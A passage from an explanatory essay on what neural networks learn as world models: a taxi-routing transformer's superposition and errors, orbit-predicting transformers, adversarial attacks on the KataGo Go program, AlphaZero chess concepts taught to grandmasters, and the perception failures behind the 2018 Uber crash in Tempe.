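The interventions therefore show that the position signal mainly determines which moves are legal, while the compass mainly determines which of those moves the network prefers. A score for completed rides combines these two effects.

### Superposition

A layer with 1,600 numbers can represent at most 1,600 intersections if each intersection has a direction at right angles to all the others. The taxi network represents more than 4,500, so their directions have to overlap. Storing more features than a network has dimensions is called superposition. The directions in the taxi network overlap more than they have to, with 90% of the variation among them in only 244 dimensions.

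An intersection's direction is on average 48° from its nearest neighbour's. The cosine of that angle is about 0.67, so a signal of strength 100 for one intersection also registers as about 67 for its neighbour. The true intersection normally still has the highest reading, but if its signal is weak and other activity adds noise, a wrong intersection can have a higher one.

The way the network arranges the directions limits the damage from confusing two intersections. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and found that the directions for 91% of them were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this arrangement affordance packing. If the network confuses two intersections where a taxi can go only north or east, its next move will be legal either way, and it can then use the positions stored at earlier steps to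 correct the mistake.

### A ride that goes wrong

The 6,400 rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were much harder than those in the training data, with a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with 9 in training. The network also wanders, because it learned from random walks. On such rides it can make 60 or more moves and still be at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1% of the positions in ordinary rides are like this. The signal for the true intersection tends to be weaker when the destination is far away, and it becomes much weaker still when the ride has also been long. The noise grows with the number of moves taken.

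The ride below is invented, but the signal strengths and overlaps in its last two rows are the medians that Beckmann and colleagues report for harmless and fatal errors. The 509 in the first row is the level to which they raised weak signals in a later experiment. Overlap is the cosine of the angle between the directions for the true intersection and its strongest rival.

| Moves taken | True signal | Rival's overlap | Legal moves in common | Result |
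|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | – | – | The true intersection has the highest reading |
| 64 | 360 | 0.65 | All | The rival has the highest reading, but the move is legal |
| 71 | 244 | 0.38 | A third | The rival has the highest reading, and the move is illegal |

After 20 moves, the network represents the taxi's position clearly, and the compass points east, toward the destination. After 64 moves, the taxi has wandered and is still 25 moves from the destination. A wrong intersection now has the highest reading, but it has the same legal moves as the true one, so the taxi makes a legal turn. At the next step, the network combines this move with the positions it stored earlier, and the true intersection has the highest reading again.

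After 71 moves, the taxi can only go north from the true intersection, but the rival is an intersection where it can go north, east or south. The true signal contributes 0.38 × 244 = 93 to the rival's reading, so noise has to add another 151 for the rival to overtake the true intersection. If noise typically changes a reading by about 56, this is less than three times the usual amount, which is likely to happen for at least one of thousands of intersections. With a signal of 509, noise would have had to add 316. Because the rival's reading now makes east appear legal and the compass favours east, the network turns onto a street that doesn't exist, which the mapping algorithm then has to draw.

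Vafa and colleagues had spread the random errors in their comparison map evenly over the rides, but the network's errors are concentrated in certain situations. In new rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated, 57% of the illegal moves happened on long rides at positions still far from the destination, although such positions made up only 5.4% of those visited. This concentration may explain why the same number of errors distorted the network's map so much more than the comparison map.

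### Failure rates and repairs

In the rides that Vafa and colleagues used for their map, the network reached the destination in 81% of rides and made an illegal move in 8.5%. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the network's activations just before each move. They then removed the noise from the part of the activations that represents position and measured how much this reduced the probability that the network gave to illegal moves.

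| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 29% | The strongest rival has almost no overlap with the true intersection | 63% |
| Fatal slip | 25% | An overlapping rival with different legal moves has the highest reading | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection has the highest reading, but rivals still make illegal moves more likely | 90% |
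| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop the ride appears far from the destination, along with high noise | 74% |

Most of the other illegal moves happened by chance. The program picks moves at random according to the probabilities the network gives them, and in these cases it picked an illegal move even though the network had given illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%.

A different repair strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the detour test, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. The repair prevented about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only a quarter of the failures in the detour test. In about 11% of detour rides, the network made no illegal move but stopped in the wrong place. The repair also needs a second program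 to track the taxi on the real map, so it helps identify the cause of the failures but would be of little use in a working navigation system.

Beckmann and colleagues also dispute what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. The network identified that intersection correctly in every pair, but 94 pairs still failed the test because of the continuations, the sequences of moves that follow the intersection. The test samples 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if the network gives any move in any of them a probability of 1% or less after the other route. If each continuation has 85 moves, a pair has 2,550 chances to fail. When the researchers changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest.

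A high compression score can be just as misleading. Early in training, a smaller network scored 0.404, although only 1.8% of its rides had no illegal moves. It presumably scored this high because it accepted similar wrong continuations after both routes.

### How far the reply reaches

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues got much worse results when they ran their tests on the two networks trained on shortest routes. They could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, and their street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. Both networks did have a working goal compass. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks largely right for these two networks, even though one of them was the best at finding short routes.

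These low figures depend partly on the method. In the network that learned from true shortest routes, a trained probe identified the current intersection correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. But teleportation worked only 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions and 35.5% with the averages. As with the Sokoban network, a probe that reads a quantity well can be a poor guide to which activations to change.

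The street steering test has a similar weakness. In the smaller network, its results got worse late in training, while the street probes and the network's driving both improved. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a good result on this test as evidence that a network represents streets, but don't treat a bad result as evidence that it doesn't.

Even the random-walk network is still unreliable, as the original study found. Its directions would sometimes send a driver into a building. It also fails the strict standard that Vafa and colleagues set, because it accepts continuations that the streets don't allow. That standard concerns how the network uses its map, whereas Beckmann and colleagues are describing the map it stores, so both groups can be right.

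The difference affects how to fix the network. If the map were wrong, the obvious remedy would be more examples of the streets it got wrong, but a network that loses track of its position on long rides needs more long rides, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest. Better training does seem to help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Some of these networks also had to predict their own next latent state from the current one and the next move. Beckmann and colleagues tested two of the smaller networks. Without outside help, the one with ordinary training completed 96.7% of rides without an illegal move, and the one with the extra objective completed 97.3%. Both were smaller than the original network and trained for longer, so it is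 unclear which change made the larger difference.

Beckmann and colleagues also needed the real map for their reanalysis, both to average the activations for each intersection and to recognise illegal moves. They therefore could not have used the same method on a neural network that had learned the layout of an unmapped place.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues later asked whether a network that makes accurate predictions has learned anything it can apply to a new task. Their example comes from astronomy. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits well enough to predict them, but Newton's law of gravity also explained the orbits and applied to many other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the planets'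 positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then measured the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when a few examples leave the answer open. For their inductive-bias probe, they repeatedly trained copies of the network on small new tasks and examined the copies' answers to other inputs. An ordinary probe reads the network's activations instead.

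For example, suppose a network has learned to continue lists of moves along a corridor that starts at cell 1. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end at cell 2. A researcher assigns each cell a label of 0 or 1 at random, trains the network briefly on a few lists with their labels, and asks it to label other lists. She then starts again with new random labels, many times over. If the network generalises according to the robot's position, it should give the two lists the same label every time. Two scores summarise the results, where m(x) is the label that the newly trained network gives to list x:

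R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in the same state)

D-IB = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | x and x′ end in different states)

On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on a corridor of five cells scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had therefore not made the network more likely to generalise according to the state of the board.

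The state of a solar system is made up of the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities. These quantities are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network's answers with those of a program that had access to the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. By Newton's law of gravity, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. It found a different formula for each of five samples. When the researchers gave the same force-prediction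 task to the program with the true state, the search recovered Newton's law from that program's answers.

The taxi reply weakens one part of this study's argument. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tend to treat different states alike if those states allow the same next moves. They also found that an Othello network trained to reconstruct boards often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves. They took these results as a sign that the networks had learned only enough about the state to predict the next move. But the taxi network also groups intersections by their legal moves and still represents nearly every one separately, so a network can group states this way and still have a detailed map.

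The reply doesn't explain the orbit network's nonsensical force law. Beckmann and colleagues did not study that network, which failed when it had to learn a new task, not when it lost track of a position on a long ride. The network might have represented the forces correctly without using them in the new task, but only examining its internals could show that.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the orbit network's internal representations and found that they captured even the planets' positions poorly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. A linear probe on the network's representations of these symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. With errors that large, points on a circular orbit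 blur into a cloud, and without accurate distances between bodies, the network cannot compute the force between them. A nonlinear probe might have recovered the positions more accurately, but this fault still differs from the taxi network's, whose map was accurate.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with small errors in their own predictions. They found that what a network learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With a very short one, it represented the forces. This is because, over a short time step Δt, the planet's motion follows

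next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and gravity determines the acceleration. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found therefore reflects how they trained their network, and doesn't show that transformers can't learn Newton's law. A researcher who probed the network with the long history only for forces might still conclude that it had no model of the orbits, when it had one in Kepler's terms.

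## Go and chess programs: what they miss and what they can teach

The taxi network had to learn Manhattan's streets from examples. AlphaZero and KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, have the rules of their games built in, so each future board they compute during a search is correct. By playing against themselves, they learn which moves are worth searching and how likely each position is to lead to a win. These judgements can be worse or better than those of human experts. KataGo misses a danger that amateurs can see, while AlphaZero's network seems to contain chess ideas that even world champions don't use.

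### Groups, liberties and rings

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures every stone in it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill either point while the other is open.

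A circular group is a group of stones that forms a ring. The smallest has eight stones around a single point, with 12 liberties outside and one inside. If White fills the 12 outside points, Black's ring has one liberty left, and White can play in the middle to capture all eight stones.

The rings that matter in real games are much larger and have some of the opponent's stones inside them, but a person can judge them in the same way. A beginner can be taught to count the ring's liberties and check whether Black can connect the ring to a safe group or capture some of the surrounding stones before White fills all the liberties.

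### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights.

The adversary also searches differently from a normal Go program. When KataGo searches, it uses its own network to decide which of its opponent's replies to consider, so it effectively assumes that its opponent plays as it does. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gives the adversary a good model of its opponent, which KataGo lacks even though both programs have a perfect model of the board.

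Wang and colleagues first trained their adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo, because a beginner that loses every game has little to learn from. They moved on to stronger versions whenever the adversary was winning often enough. The first adversary trained this way won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

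They repeated the training against this patched version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring and then captures it. The attack also works without the patch, as the figures below show. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
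| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but other tests with more games confirm that searching longer helps KataGo somewhat.

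The adversary loses to amateurs, so its wins come from a specific weakness in KataGo, not from greater skill. In most of the games it loses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary's estimates for the same games change more gradually.

### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he exploited a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

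Pelrine's version of the attack also worked better than the adversary's against other programs. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero in six of nine games at 4,096 visits, and also won at 100,000 visits. This may be because the adversary was predicting KataGo's replies, and those predictions were often wrong for a different opponent, whereas Pelrine understood the general idea and could adapt. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several more programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

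### What the activations showed

To find where KataGo's judgement goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared its activations on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone. In one position the stone completed a ring, and in the other the ring was broken. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26.

Wang and colleagues then ran the ring position through a later version of KataGo, which had been trained on circular groups. The two versions' activations differed mainly in the same channels, and the difference was much like the one produced by breaking the ring. This suggests that these channels are involved in the mistake. They did not overwrite the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved, so the evidence is weaker than that from the causal interventions on the Sokoban and taxi networks.

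The result indicates that KataGo's network responds differently to a closed ring than to a broken one. The network may therefore contain the information that a group is circular but still evaluate the group's safety incorrectly.

### Why more search did not cure the mistake

A search with the real rules can correct a wrong evaluation only if it reaches the position where the mistake becomes obvious, which here is the capture itself. Until then, KataGo's network rates the ring as safe and Black as winning. Averaging, which helped MuZero, doesn't help here because the errors all favor Black.

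Suppose KataGo is playing Black and White needs six moves to fill the last liberties of Black's ring. KataGo's network doesn't detect the threat, so it gives each of these moves a prior probability of 5%. The network also rates every position before the capture about equally, so the search distributes its visits roughly according to the priors. If Black plays elsewhere in the meantime, about 0.05^n of the visits follow White through the first n of the six moves.

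| Visits | Reach White's 2nd move | 3rd | 5th | 6th (capture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| 10 million | 25,000 | 1,250 | 3 | 0.2 |

In this example, 2,400 times as many visits extend KataGo's search by only three of White's moves, and the search probably still misses the capture. Once White has filled another liberty or two, the search finds the capture and the estimate of Black's chances drops sharply, but by then it may be too late to save the ring.

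This also explains why search helps somewhat. If White needs only three more moves, a longer search finds the capture that a short one misses. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about later attacks on KataGo, suggests that those attacks also delay the collapse beyond the network's horizon, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### The defences of 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with circular groups. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when that network used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits,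 still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. One was an arms race, in which they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defended program.

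| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with few stones inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board, and here that rule prevents the recapture. One of the network's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

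Search can defeat the last attack in the table. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, the attack's win rate falls from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Search is much less effective against the other rings, and Tseng and colleagues found that the adversary from the ninth round could beat every version of KataGo from the arms race, even when KataGo searched deeply.

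All the adversaries in the arms race captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences and find all the rings about equally easy to defend. KataGo learned to handle each kind it practised on, usually losing only a few percent of games to that adversary, and then lost to the next kind. It had apparently learned to recognise particular dangerous rings rather than to count a ring's liberties.

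The third defence was to use a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer, and the researchers suspected that this design made rings hard to judge. They trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It reached the level of a human professional but still lost to the original adversary, so convolution can't be the only cause.

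Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be the cause. If both players in a practice game rate rings as safe, neither will try to capture one, and no game will provide evidence that the rating is wrong. Sutton's Dyna missed the new shortcut in its maze for a similar reason.

### KataGo in 2026

The latest of these tests used a KataGo network from May 2024, and KataGo has changed considerably since then. Its training site lists a network from March 2026 as the strongest with a reliable rating, and a larger one has been generating practice games since April. The March network's developer trained it mostly on KataGo's public data, which presumably includes the games that start with circular groups.

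The new networks' higher ratings don't show that they are safe from the attack. The ratings come entirely from games between KataGo networks, so a weakness that all the networks share would not lower any network's rating. To measure robustness, someone would have to train a new adversary against a current network, as Tseng and colleagues did in 2024. Until then, the best estimate comes from how the earlier defences fared. The old adversary would probably lose to the 2026 networks, but a new one could probably beat them.

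The program that runs the networks has no dedicated fix either. Neither KataGo's release notes from May, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), nor the notes for its other releases since April 2025 mention circular groups. The notes do describe an experimental feature, released in October 2025 and off by default at the time, for people who analyse games with KataGo. If a user plays through a line until the search finds a good move it had missed, KataGo can use that discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position. This could help with circular groups, but only if the user already suspects where the danger is.

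Many players and some researchers treat KataGo's judgements as a reference. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using KataGo's predictions of which player will own each point. The measure hardly changed when the number of visits rose from 20 to 200. Comparing the two is a sensible check for random error, but it would not detect a mistake like the one about rings, which persists over a much larger range of visits.

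### Looking for ideas that people don't have

People have a concept of rings that the program uses badly or not at all. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to show that AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. Concepts that a program has and people lack are harder to study, because researchers can't train a probe for a concept they have never thought of.

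Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without naming them first. They published the study in the journal PNAS, after an early version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, much as researchers did with intersections in the taxi network. To find one, they used the lines of play that AlphaZero considers during its search. They took the line that the search preferred and a worse one from the same position, and looked for a direction v that scores the first higher at every step t:

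minimise |v_1| + |v_2| + … such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line, and v · z multiplies the matching numbers in v and z and adds the results. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v makes most of them zero, which keeps the concept simple. An all-zero v would also meet the condition as written, so in practice v · z⁺ has to exceed v · z⁻ by some margin.

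For example, suppose each position had only three activations, and the lines were two steps long.

| Step | Better line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |
| 2 | (5, 2, 2) | (3, 4, 2) |

The direction (1, 0, 0) works because it gives the better line scores of 4 and 5 and the worse line scores of 2 and 3. The direction (1, −1, 0) also works, but it uses an unnecessary activation. The direction (0, 1, 0) fails because it scores the two lines equally at the first step and the worse line higher at the second. In AlphaZero, each of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, so many directions could separate one pair of lines. They narrowed the choice by comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

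They also reversed the condition to find what AlphaZero avoids, such as plans that lose a piece. The method assumes that concepts correspond to directions, so it would miss any that the network represents in a more complicated way.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Most directions found this way are useless, already familiar, or specific to one position. Schut and colleagues therefore began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably require something the program learned late in training.

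They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected positions, which they call prototypes, where the same direction v separated the better line from the worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to copy the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

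The student learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. With a small set of prototypes, it could reach a level on the concept that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so at least part of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

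The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the grandmaster directions, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 out of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

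The novelty filter compares games, so it can count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely get the chance to use it. The next stage of the study, which involved four people, therefore tested more directly whether the concepts were unfamiliar.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were grandmasters who had all been world champions, and each studied three or four concepts that the others did not. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

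| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack, and brought it back to that square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. If the pawn had stayed where it was, White would be losing.

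Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess, but using them together in this kind of position, for a long-term advantage, was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before and two of four afterwards, and described one of AlphaZero's plans as useful but "not natural".

### The concept or only the examples?

All four grandmasters improved, but this is weak evidence for any particular concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each of the ten changed scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

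Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Because each change is a whole number, the standard error can't be below about 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

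The study also had no human control group. Some student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same test. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to consider quiet or strange-looking moves before obvious ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

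The final puzzles were new to the grandmasters, which rules out memorised answers but doesn't show that they learned the concepts. They may have picked up AlphaZero's general style, which would also help with new puzzles. To test this, the researchers could have taught concept A to one group and concept B to another, then given everyone puzzles on both concepts. If each group had improved more on its own concept, general style could not explain the difference. The question can't be answered from the published data, because each grandmaster studied different concepts and the individual answers are confidential.

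### Teaching by example

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts without naming them. They doubt that names would have helped much, since describing a new idea in ordinary chess terms would make it sound like an old one. They found links between the concept in the bishop puzzle and the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they could not state exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common.

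Pelrine also learned from a machine by example, since he had only the adversary's games to study. He came away with a method that people can explain to each other. KataGo practised on far more circular positions than he did, but it still failed when the shape of the ring changed. People already understand groups and liberties, so once they know that rings are vulnerable, they can apply those ideas to a ring of any shape.

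Examples work well in board games because the student and the teacher see the same board, and a strong program can check every answer. They are less useful for finding out what the program's concept is. Suppose a grandmaster practices on four puzzles, and in each one the winning move both retreats a piece and provokes a pawn move. He may learn to retreat when the concept is about the pawn, and he will still solve every new puzzle in which the winning move does both. A puzzle that allowed only one of the two would reveal the difference, but to design it, the researchers would first have to suspect what he had misunderstood.

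## Self-driving cars whose predictions failed

A self-driving car has to predict where the people around it will go, without rules like those that let KataGo compute the exact board position after any move. A wrong prediction can injure or kill someone. Investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of two such failures, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023.

### From detection to a plan

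The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system Uber was testing in Tempe turned sensor data into driving decisions.

The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It tracked each object, recording its positions over time and calculating its speed and direction. It also classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It used the category and the tracking history to predict several paths the object might take. If one of these crossed the car's planned path, the car slowed down or steered around the object.

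The category mattered because the system usually used it to assign the object a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object in the "other" category, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The tracking history mattered because the system can't determine from a single position whether an object is moving, or how fast. Suppose an object is 30 feet to the left of the car's path, and a second ago it was 35 feet away. The system can calculate from these two positions that the object is approaching the path at 5 feet per second and will reach it in 6 seconds.

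Predicting how road users will move from their category works well as long as the category is right and they behave as is typical of it, but neither condition held in Tempe.

### Tempe: one pedestrian, three labels

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB investigators reconstructed the following timeline from data Uber provided.

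| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
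| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane, directly in its path |

Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the woman's tracking history and treated her as a new object. It had been tracking her for three seconds when it first labelled her a bicycle, but it predicted that the bicycle would stay still because it had no earlier positions for this new object.

When the system kept one label for the woman long enough to build up some history of her movement, its prediction was wrong for a different reason. The system assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane, so it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a motionless object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the car's lane for that plan to work, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

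Even if the system had labelled the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted that the person would cross the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed speed and direction, and only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

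After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. The company then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result comes from Uber's own simulation, and it doesn't show which change was responsible, because the new version included other changes too.

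### Readable categories with a goal missing

The labels and predicted paths in Uber's system were in ordinary words, so investigators could tell what it represented without a probe and use the same words to explain why it failed. This part of the world model was easy to read compared with the latent state of MuZero or DreamerV3.

The categories could separate a bicycle from a car, but they were still too coarse to separate a cyclist riding along a lane from a person pushing a bicycle across it. The label "bicycle" was partly correct, since there was a bicycle in the road, but the goal the system assigned with that label was wrong.

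The software had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from intersections. An engineer could have found this gap before the crash by reading the list of goals and asking what else pedestrians do. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from intersections. Their training also covered jaywalkers.

Because the list of what the system could represent was readable, the failure was easy to explain afterwards, and Uber could see what to repair. Readability did not prevent the failure, because readers still had to notice what the list left out. Engineers who build world models on human concepts face the same problem, since they can leave out a concept that everyone has.

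Part of the failure also remains unexplained, because the process that assigned the labels was not readable. The timeline records each label, but not what in the sensor data made the system choose "vehicle" at one moment and "other" a tenth of a second later.

### The brakes and the operator

The wrong predictions used up most of the available time, but the car still had 1.2 seconds to slow down. To avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, Uber had designed the system to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. The system gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

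After this one-second period, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency, too close to stop within Uber's braking limits. Braking at once could have slowed it a little, to about 35 mph at impact, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds that ignores any delay in the brakes. Uber later allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph with the same maximum force.

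The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize competing commands.

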